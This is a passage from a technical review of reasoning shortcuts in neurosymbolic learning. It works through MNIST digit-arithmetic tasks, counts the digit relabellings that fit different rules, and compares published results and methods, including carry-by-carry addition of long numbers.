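| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The odd digits work the same way. If the network reads a 1 as 1 + c, it must read 3 as 3 + c, 5 as 5 − c, 7 as 7 − c and 9 as 9 − c. c must be at least 0 because of the 9 and at most 5 because of the 5, which again leaves six solutions. Any even solution can be combined with any odd one, so N is 36 and there are 35 shortcuts.

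Marconato and colleagues give seven solutions for each line, and so 49 in all. They exclude 0, 1 and 3 from the possible readings of an 8. But 3 is a valid reading, as the last row of the table shows, and they should have excluded 2 and 9 as well as 0 and 1. Reading an 8 as 2 would require the network to read a 4 as 10, and reading it as 9 would require the network to read a 0 as −1.

Only one of the 35 shortcuts never gives two digits the same name. It has d = 5 and c = 5, and it adds 5 to digits 0 to 4 and subtracts 5 from digits 5 to 9, which exchanges the even digits with the odd ones. It gets the training sums right because each of the eight equations happens to contain one low digit and one high digit, so the errors cancel. Its digit accuracy is zero and its matched accuracy is 100%.

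On new pairs, this shortcut still works whenever one digit is low and the other high, which covers 34 of the 84 ordered pairs missing from training, or 40%. Two low digits give a sum 10 too high, and two high digits give a sum 10 too low. Other shortcuts do worse. A model with d = 3 and c = 2 fits the training answers equally well, but its errors cancel in only 8 of the 84 new pairs, or about 10%.

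### What the networks learned

Marconato and colleagues trained three systems with shared classifiers on MNIST-EvenOdd, and all three learned shortcuts. The researchers scored answers and digits with F1 and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| System | Answer F1 | Digit F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| Semantic loss | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.98 | 0.003 |

The semantic loss model had an extra neural layer that predicted the sum from the digit scores, so it could give the right sum even when the two digits it read did not add up to that sum. The other two models had to add the digits they read. In their best runs, both used only three digit names for all ten digits. The algebra allows this in exactly two ways. With d = 3 and c = 2, the network reads every digit as 3, 5 or 7, and with d = 2 and c = 3, as 2, 4 or 6.

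These scores are lower than chance would explain. If each run had landed on one of the 36 solutions at random, it would have had an 11 in 36 chance of reading at least the even or the odd digits correctly. All ten runs would fail to do so only about 3% of the time, but they all failed for three systems. Results were even further below chance on a smaller task in the same paper. Its equations are 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4, which allow one shortcut, reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The digit F1 was again zero for every system, although DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks also got many of the sums wrong.

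For MNIST-EvenOdd, part of the reason may lie in the first steps of training. At the start, a label of 10 spreads credit evenly over the digits 1 to 9, whose average is 5, half the label. With complete sums, each digit appears with many partners, which soon corrects this, but here each digit has only one or two. For example, 4 and 8 both appear with the labels 10 and 12, so if the equations are equally common, both digits start with the same credit, centred on 5.5. The first updates therefore pull the readings towards the middle of the range, but the true digits are at one end, where d = 0 and c = 0.

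Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, measured how shortcut models perform on new digit pairs. They trained DeepProbLog on two tasks, first the four even equations above and then all sums of two odd digits. The second task includes doubles such as 3 + 3, so it determines the odd digits completely. Their out-of-distribution test had 4,000 examples of digit pairs that appeared in neither task. Each example combined an even digit with an odd one, or two even digits in a new pairing such as 8 + 8.

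Networks tend to forget an earlier task when they learn a new one, so several methods in the study store 1,000 earlier examples and keep training on them. DER++ stores the sums for these examples along with the model's earlier outputs. COOL, the researchers' own method, also preserves the model's earlier digit readings. The table gives accuracies for runs in which 10% of the examples in each task also had digit labels.

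| Method | Answers | Digits | Answers on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 59.9% | 49.4% | 12.3% |
| DER++ | 82.1% | 49.4% | 5.0% |
| COOL | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |

DER++ had the best answer accuracy on the familiar equations and the worst on new pairs. Its results are close to those calculated algebraically for a shortcut. A model that reads the odd digits correctly and the even digits according to any of the five wrong solutions has a digit accuracy of 50%, averaged over the two tasks. Of the 67 ordered pairs that neither task contains, it gets only four right (0 + 8 and 2 + 6, in either order), or 6% if all pairs are equally common in the test.

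The digit labels did not prevent DER++ from learning the shortcut. Marconato and colleagues explain that such a model can learn the even digits properly during the first task and lose them during the second, because the shortcut fits the stored sums as well as the correct digits do. Without any digit labels, no method, including COOL, got more than 13% of the new pairs right.

The most common shortcut was d = 5, in which the network reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. The researchers attributed this to handwriting, since a 4 can look like a 9, and once the network reads 4s as 9s, the equations force the other four misreadings. This explanation makes sense when the network has learned what a 9 looks like from the odd sums, but it cannot explain why the same shortcut also appeared in training on the even equations alone, where the network never saw a 9.

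### Adding equations one at a time

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that existing systems usually settle on one of the readings that fit and report it with high confidence. A user therefore gets no warning from the probabilities. A task from their work, MNIST-Half, is small enough to solve by hand. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and four equations:

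0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The first two equations fix 0 and 1. If the network reads a 2 as t, it must read a 3 as 5 − t and a 4 as 6 − t. If it can output only 0 to 4, t can be 2, 3 or 4, which gives three solutions. One is correct and the other two are shortcuts. The first shortcut reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the second reads them as 4, 1 and 2. A network that could also output 5 to 9 would have six solutions. Adding a fifth equation, 0 + 2 = 2, sets t to 2 and leaves only the correct solution.

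*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* tests whether training follows this algebra. Its experiments start with the four equations, add 0 + 2 = 2, and then add 0 + 3 = 3, 0 + 4 = 4 or both. The last two equations are redundant because they exclude none of the solutions that remain after adding 0 + 2 = 2. Each system trained on 10,000 examples for five passes through the data. The table gives digit accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP connects a network to a logic program, and the matrix method is the paper's own.

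| | Four equations | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | With 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Logic tensor networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
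| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With four equations, the best systems scored 41%. Either shortcut would give this score, because both read only the 0s and 1s correctly, and these make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of the five digits.

With the fifth equation, the true digits are the only solution, but only NeurASP came close to finding it, and only when its program listed the digit pairs one by one. With a general addition rule instead, it stayed at 41%. Those runs had most likely reached a local minimum. They can't have ended in a shortcut in the formal sense, because a network that misreads 2s gets 0 + 2 wrong.

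The redundant equations helped a great deal, even though they ruled out no additional readings of the digits. Only one reading fits 0 + 0 = 0, so the network can learn to read 0s immediately. After that, 0 + 3 = 3 works almost like a digit label for the 3. Without this equation, the network can learn about 3s only from 2 + 3 = 5, which helps little until it reads 2s correctly.

The lowest scores have other causes. Logic tensor networks stayed at 19.1%, the score of a network that reads every image as 0, since 19.1% of the test images are 0s. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is harder to explain, because any reading that satisfies 0 + 0 = 0 gets the 0s right and scores at least 19%, and blind guessing would score about the same. Since DeepProbLog learns to read digits well from ordinary sums, its low score looks more like a fault in the set-up than a failure to learn, perhaps a mismatch between the class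 numbers used in training and in scoring.

The matrix method's results also need some caution. In the paper's worked example, its rule for the label 5 accepts only a 2 followed by a 3, while ordinary addition would also accept a 1 and a 4. Such a rule practically reveals the digits and excludes both shortcuts. The 41% result with four equations suggests that the version in the experiment was less strict, but the example leaves some doubt about whether all the systems solved the same problem.

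### Finding shortcuts before training

For sums, a drawing with a dot for each digit and a line between any two digits that occur together in training shows whether the pairs determine the digits. If the network reads the digit at one end of a line too high, it must read the other too low by the same amount, so the errors alternate in sign from dot to dot. A double such as 0 + 0 forces the error at that digit to be zero, and therefore every error in the connected part of the drawing. A closed loop with an odd number of lines, such as 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3, has the same effect, because going round it shows that each digit's error must equal its own negative. In a connected part with neither a double nor an odd loop, the error at one digit can take any value that keeps the readings between 0 and 9, and it fixes the other errors.

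The even digits in MNIST-EvenOdd form an open chain, 0–6–4–8–2, so d is free. In MNIST-Half, the chain 3–2–4 is separate from 0 and 1 until 0 + 2 = 2 connects it to the double 0 + 0. Ten well-chosen equations are enough for all ten digits: nine that connect them and one double. Sometimes the double is unnecessary because every digit must lie between 0 and 9. Adding 0 + 1 = 1 to MNIST-EvenOdd excludes all 35 shortcuts, because it requires d + c = 0 and neither number can be negative, so both must be zero.

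Other rules can't be drawn so conveniently, but a computer can still count the solutions, as Marconato and colleagues note. One way is to turn each statement of the form "the network reads i as j" into a yes/no variable, which makes 100 variables for a shared classifier and ten digits. Each digit must have exactly one reading, and every combination in the training data must get its correct answer. A program called a model counter counts the settings of the variables that meet these conditions, and subtracting one for the correct reading gives the number of shortcuts.

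Bortolotti and colleagues published rsbench, a collection of test tasks affected by shortcuts, in 2024. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, it also includes formal procedures for checking whether a task has shortcuts. Such a check takes place before training and needs no images, but it requires information about which digit combinations the training data contain. Someone with no digit labels would have to assume which combinations those are.

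*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* examines when a set of constraints has exactly one solution, and proves that no quick method is likely to answer this in general. A proposed shortcut is easy to confirm by trying it on each constraint, but showing that none exists is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is also hard (#P-complete), as is finding the smallest set of extra constraints that would exclude them (NP-hard). This difficulty matters little with ten digits and a few equations, but it could matter with hundreds of concepts.

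The paper also looks for simpler signs that a task is safe. An obvious one is that exchanging the names of any two digits always breaks some constraint. This is necessary for a task to have only one solution, but not sufficient. In MNIST-EvenOdd, any single exchange from the true digits breaks an equation, but the shortcut of making five exchanges at once (0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on) breaks none. The paper's own counterexample has three digits, each one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, and no single exchange turns one into another. In this example the constraints connect every digit to the others, so connection alone doesn't guarantee a unique solution either.

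Most of this analysis considers only one-to-one relabellings, in which no two digits share a name. Under this restriction, MNIST-Half has a single solution even with four equations, because both of its shortcuts give two digits the same name. But an ordinary classifier can do this, and the 41% scores suggest that some did. Finding no one-to-one shortcuts therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts unless something in the training prevents the classifier from giving two digits the same name. If shortcuts remain, a few digit labels may be enough to exclude them. In the paper's example with the equations 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, two labels are enough to reduce eight one-to-one solutions to the correct one.

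In 2024, Yang and colleagues used a statistical analysis to relate the risk of a shortcut to the complexity of the rules, the number of training examples and the range of functions that the network can represent. The complexity of the rules matters because an answer with many possible explanations leaves more room for a wrong one. They also show that zero expected loss on the answers to new examples of the same kind puts no limit on the expected loss on the digits. Marconato and colleagues discuss this as an impossibility result in their overview of shortcuts. Under the logarithmic loss, for example, a network that is certain of a shortcut gives every correct sum a probability of 1, so its answer loss is zero. But it gives the correct digits a probability of 0, so its digit loss is infinite.

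This is consistent with the earlier bound from Wang and colleagues, which assumes that the images are independent, so every digit is sometimes paired with itself. MNIST-EvenOdd has no such pairs, and adding more examples of its 16 combinations would not remove any of the 35 shortcuts.

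## Parity, remainders, products and maxima

Suppose a shared classifier again trains on pairs of images, with all hundred ordered pairs of digits equally common, and only the rule changes. The answer label might now be the product of the digits or the parity of their sum. The rule determines how many relabellings fit the training data and how often the model can misread one of the two digits and still get the right answer. The table gives both for five rules. Its last column treats every possible misreading of a digit as equally likely.

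| Rule | Possible answer labels | Relabellings that fit | Single misreadings that leave the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 1 | 0% |
| Sum modulo 10 | 10 | 2 | 0% |
| Parity of the sum | 2 | 19,531,250 | 44% |
| Product | 37 | 1 | 10% |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | 37% |

The number of possible labels is a poor guide to whether a task allows a shortcut or how many misreadings go undetected. The sum modulo 10 and the maximum both have ten labels, but only the sum modulo 10 allows a shortcut. Misreading one digit always changes the sum modulo 10, while more than a third of such misreadings leave the maximum unchanged.

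### Parity of the sum

The parity label is 0 if the two digits have an even sum and 1 if they have an odd sum. A relabelling a fits if a(i) + a(j) always has the same parity as i + j. If the network reads one even digit as odd, it must get the parity of every other digit wrong too, or some pair would have the wrong label. The relabelling therefore keeps the parity of all ten digits or changes the parity of all ten. Either way, each digit has five possible readings, so the number of relabellings that fit is

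2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250

Only one of these is intended. Pairs of equal digits were enough to identify the digits from ordinary sums, but they don't help here because their sum is always even.

A network can fit the labels with only two digit names, for example by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. It then has 100% answer accuracy and about 20% digit accuracy. In the XOR task with only 0s and 1s, the swapped network told the two shapes apart, so its matched accuracy was 100%. Here, matched accuracy is also about 20%, because no renaming can separate digits that the network has merged. The network has still learned to sort the ten handwritten shapes into the right two groups of five.

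### Sums modulo 10

The sum modulo 10 is the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 8 has the label 5. Let e(i) be the error a(i) − i. A relabelling fits if e(i) + e(j) is a multiple of 10 for every pair. For two equal digits, 2e(i) must be a multiple of 10, so e(i) is 0 or 5 modulo 10. If one digit had an error of 0 and another an error of 5, the label for that pair would be wrong by 5, so all ten digits must have the same error. This leaves exactly two solutions, the true digits and a shortcut that adds 5 to every digit.

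| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The shortcut reads 3 and 4 as 8 and 9, for example, and both pairs have a sum ending in 7. Its digit accuracy is zero and its matched accuracy is 100%. The same relabelling fitted the eight equations of MNIST-EvenOdd but failed on most new pairs, whereas here it works for all hundred digit pairs. It would fail here only if the label included the tens digit, since 0 + 0 would become 5 + 5 = 10.

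Other divisors give very different counts:

| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabellings that fit | 19,531,250 | 186,624 | 1,024 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With an odd divisor, the pairs of equal digits force the network to get every digit's remainder right, so it can confuse only digits that share a remainder. If the divisor is 9, those are 0 and 9. If it is 11 or more, no two digits share a remainder, so the digits are identifiable even though the label may differ from the full sum.

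Remainders also make the start of training harder. An ordinary sum of 0 shows that both images are 0s, but a remainder modulo 10 on its own gives no information about either image, because every digit has exactly one partner that produces it. If the network starts by giving every digit a probability of 0.1, each label gives equal credit to all ten digits. This matches the current probabilities, so the gradient is zero. The same is true for parity. Real networks start with small random differences between the digits, and these determine the direction of training. If the starting weights have the same random distribution for every output, the shortcut and the true digits are equally likely, so about half of the successful runs on sums modulo 10 should end in the shortcut.

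### Symmetries of a rule

A symmetry of a rule is a reversible renaming of the digits that never changes the answer. Applying two symmetries in a row or undoing one gives another symmetry, so the symmetries form a mathematical group. For sums, products and maxima, the group contains only the renaming that changes nothing. For sums modulo 10, it also contains the shift by 5. For parity, it has 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 members, because a renaming can rearrange the even digits, rearrange the odd digits, and swap the two sets.

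That is far fewer than 19,531,250 because most of the relabellings that fit parity give several digits the same name and can't be undone. But when all hundred pairs occur in training, the group still shows whether any shortcut exists. Suppose a relabelling fits and gives the digits i and j the same name. Then replacing i with j doesn't change the answer, whatever the other digit in the pair is, so exchanging i and j is a symmetry. If the only symmetry is the one that changes nothing, there are therefore no shortcuts of either kind. This doesn't carry over to training data with missing pairs. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* points out that a renaming outside the group may still turn one solution into another, because a symmetry has to work for all solutions.

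The symmetries also affect how many digits must be labelled to remove the ambiguity. For sums modulo 10, a label for any one digit is enough, because the two solutions differ on every digit. For parity, one label shows whether the network has swapped even and odd, but 5⁹ = 1,953,125 relabellings still fit. Excluding every shortcut requires labels for all ten digits, or for eight (four even and four odd) if the network can't give two digits the same name.

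*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses symmetries to correct the overconfidence of networks that have learned a shortcut. The method averages the network's output over the whole group of symmetries. With sums modulo 10, if a network assigns probability 1 to the pair 3 and 5, averaging changes this to one half for 3 and 5 and one half for 8 and 0. The predicted label stays the same because both sums end in 8. The averaging has to treat the pair as a whole, since averaging each image separately would also give some probability to 3 and 0, which has the wrong sum.

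They tested this on single images of the digits 0 to 5, with one label for 0, one shared by 1 and 2, and one shared by 3, 4 and 5. The network got 99.6% of these labels right. On the digits with shared labels, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 59 percentage points, and averaging reduced this to about 1 point. In a second test, on XOR, the network without averaging settled on one of the two namings in more than half of the runs. Averaging brings the network's confidence close to its accuracy, but it doesn't make the readings correct, and it requires knowing the rule's symmetries in advance.

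### Products and the digit 0

Products determine the digits. For two equal digits, a correct answer means a(i)² = i², so a(i) = i. Products also determine the digits when each position has its own classifier. Because 1 × 1 = 1, both classifiers must read 1 correctly. Because i × 1 = i and 1 × i = i, both must then read every other digit correctly too.

Most products also narrow down the digits more than sums do. A product other than 0 comes from at most four ordered pairs, while a sum of 9 comes from ten. A product of 49 can only be 7 × 7. But 19 of the hundred pairs contain a 0, and they all have the same product. The probability that the model gives to a product of 0 is

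P(0) = 1 − (1 − p_A(0)) × (1 − p_B(0))

Suppose the label is the product of two digits. Image A shows a 0, which the network recognises with probability 0.99. Image B shows a 3, which the network reads as 3 with probability 0.6 and as 8 with probability 0.4. The label 0 has probability 0.99 whether B is read as 3 or 8, so the credit for B is split in the same proportions as the current probabilities, and B gets no gradient. If the label were the sum, all the credit would go to 3. With products, an image of a 0 is almost useless for learning about its partner, and an image of a 1 is helpful instead. If the network also gives B some probability of being a 0, a small gradient remains, but it raises that probability whatever B shows.

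This does little harm when nine out of ten partners are not 0. But if a digit such as 7 were paired only with 0s in the training data, the network could read it as any of the ten digits and still get every training product right.

### Misreadings that leave the product right

An August 2026 experiment in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* compared the ten sum-trained models mentioned earlier with ten trained the same way on products. The test used 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each combination of digits, giving 20,000 results per rule.

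| Result | Sum models | Product models |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits right | 19,353 | 19,398 |
| A digit wrong, answer right | 0 | 94 |
| Answer wrong | 647 | 508 |

The product models read digits about as well as the sum models. If mistakes on the two images are independent, both read about 98.4% to 98.5% of digits correctly. But the product models made 94 errors that did not affect the answer, all on pairs whose product was 0. In 66 of these, the model read the 0 correctly but mistook the other digit for a different nonzero digit, for example reading 0 and 1 as 0 and 3. In 26, it read the other digit as a second 0. In the remaining two, both digits were 0 and the model misread one of them.

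A further run tested whether these errors depend on the handwritten 0 or on its role in multiplication. The rule added 3 to each digit, modulo 10, before multiplying, so a 7 counted as a 0. Ten new models made 33 errors that left the answer correct. All 33 involved the label for pairs containing a 7, and none involved the label for ordinary 0s. The errors had moved to the digit that now made every product 0.

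In these errors, the models misread a few unclear images, though they read nearly all images of each digit correctly. The errors are not reasoning shortcuts, since no wrong relabelling of the digits fits all the products. A misreading leaves the product right only when the other digit is 0, which should happen about one time in ten because a tenth of the other digits are 0s.

The paper calculated this more precisely from each model's own rate of confusing one digit with another, assuming that errors on the two images are independent. This baseline predicts 6.2 such errors per model, almost all of them at a product of 0. The actual average was 9.4, and all ten models were above their baseline. The paper suggests that training produced the excess. That is hard to reconcile with a shared classifier, which processes each image separately, so a 0 next to a 3 can't make it misread the 3 more often.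 Chance in the choice of test images seems more likely. All ten models read the same 2,000 pairs, so a few unclear images that happened to be paired with 0s would raise the count for every model. The run with 7 in the role of 0 had only 3.3 errors per model, which also suggests that the number depends heavily on the images used.

Adding digit labels to a quarter of the training pairs with a product of 0 made little difference. The count was 101 with the labels and 94 without them. This makes sense if the network had already learned those digits from their pairings with other digits.

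The paper also used the symmetries of the digit pairs behind each label to predict where errors might occur. The version of this analysis for a shared classifier marks 13 labels as ambiguous, including a sum of 2, which can be 1 + 1 or 0 + 2. Twelve of them had no errors in which the digits were wrong but the answer was right. Such an error requires the model to misread both digits in ways that cancel out, which is very rare when it reads over 98% of digits correctly. In a repeat with separate classifiers for the two positions, it happened once in 20,000 sums, when a model read 2 and 7 as 7 and 2.

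### Maxima

When the label is the larger of the two digits, pairs of equal digits again identify every digit, since the maximum of i and i is i. But large digits determine the label much more often than small ones. The digit d is the maximum in 2d + 1 of the hundred pairs, so 9 is the label for 19 pairs and 0 for only one.

The difference appears at the first training step. A pair containing a 9 always has the label 9, so if the network starts with equal probabilities, 53% of the credit for an image of a 9 goes to 9 and about 5% to each other digit. For an image of a 0, the label depends on the partner's digit, and on average 21% of the credit goes to 0 and 15% to 1. Later in training, fewer mistakes on small digits are corrected, because half of all possible misreadings of a 0 leave the maximum unchanged, compared with a tenth of the misreadings of a 9.

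As a result, a model can be very bad at one digit and still have high answer accuracy. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and all other digits correctly, it gets the maximum wrong only when both digits are 0. Its answer accuracy is 99%, although its digit accuracy is 90%. If it instead reads every 9 as an 8, its answer accuracy drops to 81%. With sums, 99% answer accuracy would require reading about 99.5% of digits correctly.

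Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, analyse such differences for any rule. Let r(i) be the share of images that show the digit i, and H(i, k) the probability that the network reads an i as a k. For two images,

answer error = Σ r(i) × r(j) × H(i, k) × H(j, l)

where the sum covers all cases in which the readings k and l give a different answer from the true digits i and j. For each digit, they then calculate the highest error rate that is compatible with a given answer error. The solution must use valid probabilities, so each row of H contains no negative numbers and adds up to 1. Their earlier bound on the overall digit error left out these conditions, which is one reason it was so loose.

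When only the maximum is given and all digits are equally common, 0 has the highest possible error rate and 9 the lowest. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on this task, and 0 was the hardest digit for it to learn.

If the ten labels are equally common instead, the order changes and 0 has the lowest bound. For a tenth of all maxima to be 0, a tenth of all pairs must consist of two 0s, so about 32% of images must show a 0 (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.1). A similar calculation gives about 5% for 9. Balancing either the digits or the labels in the training data therefore does not guarantee similar accuracy on all digits.

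### Correcting unequal error rates

The corrections that Wang and colleagues propose use the frequency of each digit, estimated from the answer labels alone. For the maximum of two digits, the share of labels equal to 0 is r(0)², the share equal to 0 or 1 is (r(0) + r(1))², and so on, so each frequency can be calculated from the ones before it. For other rules, they use gradient descent to search for frequencies that would produce the observed labels. These estimates can't reveal a shortcut that comes from a symmetry. With sums modulo 10, for example, swapping the frequencies of 0 and 5, of 1 and 6, and so on leaves the label frequencies unchanged.

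One correction uses a linear program during training to choose provisional digit labels for each batch of examples. These labels are as close as possible to the network's current readings, while fitting every example's answer label and using each digit about as often as the estimate predicts. The network then trains on them. This prevents it from neglecting 0s, which rarely affect the answer. A second method, CAROT, adjusts the trained network's outputs on a batch of test images to bring them closer to the estimated frequencies.

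The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent after training on 3,000 examples labelled with the maximum of three, four or five equally common digits. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Three images | Four images | Five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 84.2 ± 11.9 | 73.8 ± 2.4 | 59.9 ± 5.6 |
| Semantic loss, CAROT | 84.6 ± 11.5 | 73.1 ± 3.1 | 60.3 ± 5.2 |
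| Linear program | 96.1 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 4.8 | 59.9 ± 6.6 |
| Linear program, CAROT | 96.1 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 2.4 | 59.7 ± 6.4 |

The linear program helped a lot with three images but not at all with five. A shortage of informative examples probably explains much of this. The maximum of five digits is 0 in only one in 100,000 examples, and 2 or less in 0.24% of them, or about seven of the 3,000. Even if training uses the fact that a tenth of all images are 0s, the examples give almost no evidence about which ones. Wang and colleagues also saved computing time by considering only some of the digit combinations that fit each label, which may have lowered accuracy further.

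When some digits were much more common than others, it was less clear how best to estimate their frequencies. At the strongest imbalance tested, with three images, semantic loss reached 66.7%. The linear program reached 72.2% with frequencies estimated from the labels and 77.2% with a simpler running estimate. But the 72.2% result had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so three runs are too few to tell which estimate is better.

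## Long numbers and handwritten formulas

At most ten pairs of single digits add up to any given total, so a computer can list them all. Listing becomes impractical when the images form longer numbers. Two numbers of N digits each have 10²ᴺ possible readings, which is 10,000 for two-digit numbers and 10³⁰ for 15-digit numbers. Knowing the total rules out most of these but still leaves many. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) gives 64 ways to get 135 from two-digit numbers, and around 10¹⁵ ways to get each total from 15-digit numbers. In the paper's timings, DeepProbLog took about a hundred times longer with every digit added to both numbers.

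### Adding one column at a time

In written addition, a column affects the next one only through the carry, which is 0 or 1. A program can therefore work from right to left and keep just two probabilities after each column. Let fᵢ(c) be the probability that the network's readings of the last i columns give the correct last i digits of the total and a carry of c. Before the first column, f₀(0) = 1 and f₀(1) = 0. Each further column follows the rule

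fᵢ₊₁(c′) = Σ fᵢ(c) × p(a) × q(b), over all a, b and c for which a + b + c = s + 10c′

Here p and q are the network's probabilities for the two images in the column, and s is the digit of the total below them. After the last column, the likelihood of the total is f(1) if the total has an extra 1 at the front and f(0) if it doesn't.

Suppose the images show 28 and 35, and the label is 63. A half-trained network reads the 2 as 2 with probability 0.6 and as 3 with probability 0.4. It reads the 8 as 8 (0.6) or 3 (0.4), the 3 as 3 (0.9) or 8 (0.1), and the 5 as 5 (0.7) or 0 (0.3).

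| Column | Readings that fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 5 = 13, carry 1 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Units | 3 + 0 = 3, carry 0 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Tens, after a carry of 1 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Tens, after a carry of 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

The likelihood of 63 is 0.42 × 0.54 + 0.12 × 0.36 = 0.27. The correct reading, 28 + 35, gets 84% of the credit, and 33 + 30 gets the rest. The units column alone would have given the correct pair, 8 and 5, only 78%, but the tens column fits better with a carry of 1, which raises their credit.

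For a given digit a and carry c, only one digit b produces the right s, so each column needs at most 20 products. Two 100-digit numbers need about 2,000, compared with 10²⁰⁰ possible readings. This is dynamic programming, solving a large problem as a chain of small ones and storing each result. DeepSoftLog, a logic system from 2023, already added numbers this way. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme, with one table for the digits of the total and another for the carries, and multiplies the probabilities of the correct digits. This gives the exact likelihood only if each probability is calculated assuming the columns to its right are correct, which the paper's description leaves unclear. Without that assumption, the example would give 0.235 instead of 0.27.

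*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) uses the credit directly as provisional digit labels. The paper describes this as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between calculating such labels and fitting a model to them. The gradient is the same as for the marginal likelihood loss, but computing it doesn't require differentiating through the addition program. With 100-digit numbers, this cut training time from 36 minutes to 9 and peak memory from 91 gigabytes to 36.

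### Where the first information comes from

At the start of training, most columns provide almost no information, because each digit of the total works like a sum modulo 10. But the front of the total gives the whole sum of the leading digits, apart from an unknown carry. A total of 63, for example, means that the tens digits add up to 5 or 6. Seven pairs of digits add up to 6 and six add up to 5, so a carry of 0 is slightly more likely than a carry of 1, which gives the units column a weak signal. In longer numbers, the signal weakens about tenfold with each further column to the right. With two 100-digit numbers, nearly all of the first useful gradient therefore comes from the two leading images out of 200.

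The same classifier reads every position, so what it learns from the leading digits helps it read the others. Once it reads one digit in a column reliably, the total narrows the other down to two neighbouring values, and the columns on either side usually determine the carry.

The carries also rule out the shift by 5 that sums modulo 10 allow. Shifting every digit by 5 would change the carry in half of all digit pairs, and each wrong carry makes the next digit of the total wrong.

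Longer numbers mean fewer examples, because experimenters usually use each MNIST image only once. The 60,000 training images make 7,500 sums of four-digit numbers, 2,000 of 15-digit numbers or 300 of 100-digit numbers, including those set aside for validation.

### The ceiling set by reading errors

The more digits a model has to read, the less likely it is to read them all correctly. If it reads 99% of digits correctly and its mistakes are independent, its answer accuracy on sums of two N-digit numbers is about 0.99²ᴺ, which is 92% for N = 4, 74% for N = 15 and 13% for N = 100. So 74% on 15-digit numbers is a good result.

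Jiao and colleagues compared several systems, with training limited to 24 hours. DeepStochLog and DeepSoftLog are exact, but only DeepSoftLog works carry by carry. Scallop, EXAL and A-NeSI approximate the likelihood in ways explained below. All figures are answer accuracies in per cent, and those for EM-NeSy come from Seibt and colleagues.

| System | N = 4 | N = 15 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if 99% of digits are right | 92.3 | 74.0 | 13.4 |
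| DeepStochLog | 92.7 | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5 | 77.1 | timed out |
| DeepProofLog, column by column | 94.0 | 80.8 | 37.8 |
| EM-NeSy, column by column | 92.5 | 74.9 | 9.2 |
| Scallop, best few explanations | 92.3 | timed out | timed out |
| EXAL, sampling | 91.8 | 73.3 | timed out |
| DeepProofLog, sampling | 93.5 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| A-NeSI, learned inference | 92.6 | 75.9 | timed out |

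DeepProofLog beats the expected figures because its classifier reads more than 99% of digits correctly. Its answer accuracy of 37.8% at N = 100 corresponds to a digit accuracy of 99.5%, while EM-NeSy's 9.2% corresponds to 98.8%. A difference of less than one percentage point in digit accuracy therefore produces a gap of 28.6 points in answer accuracy. Seibt and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data and Jiao and colleagues for up to 5,000, which may explain the difference.

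The results for very long numbers are also imprecise. The 10,000 MNIST test images make only 50 sums of two 100-digit numbers, and EM-NeSy's accuracy on them had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across runs. With 500-digit numbers, the test images make just ten sums, so DeepProofLog's 6.0% accuracy over five runs means it got three totals right out of fifty.

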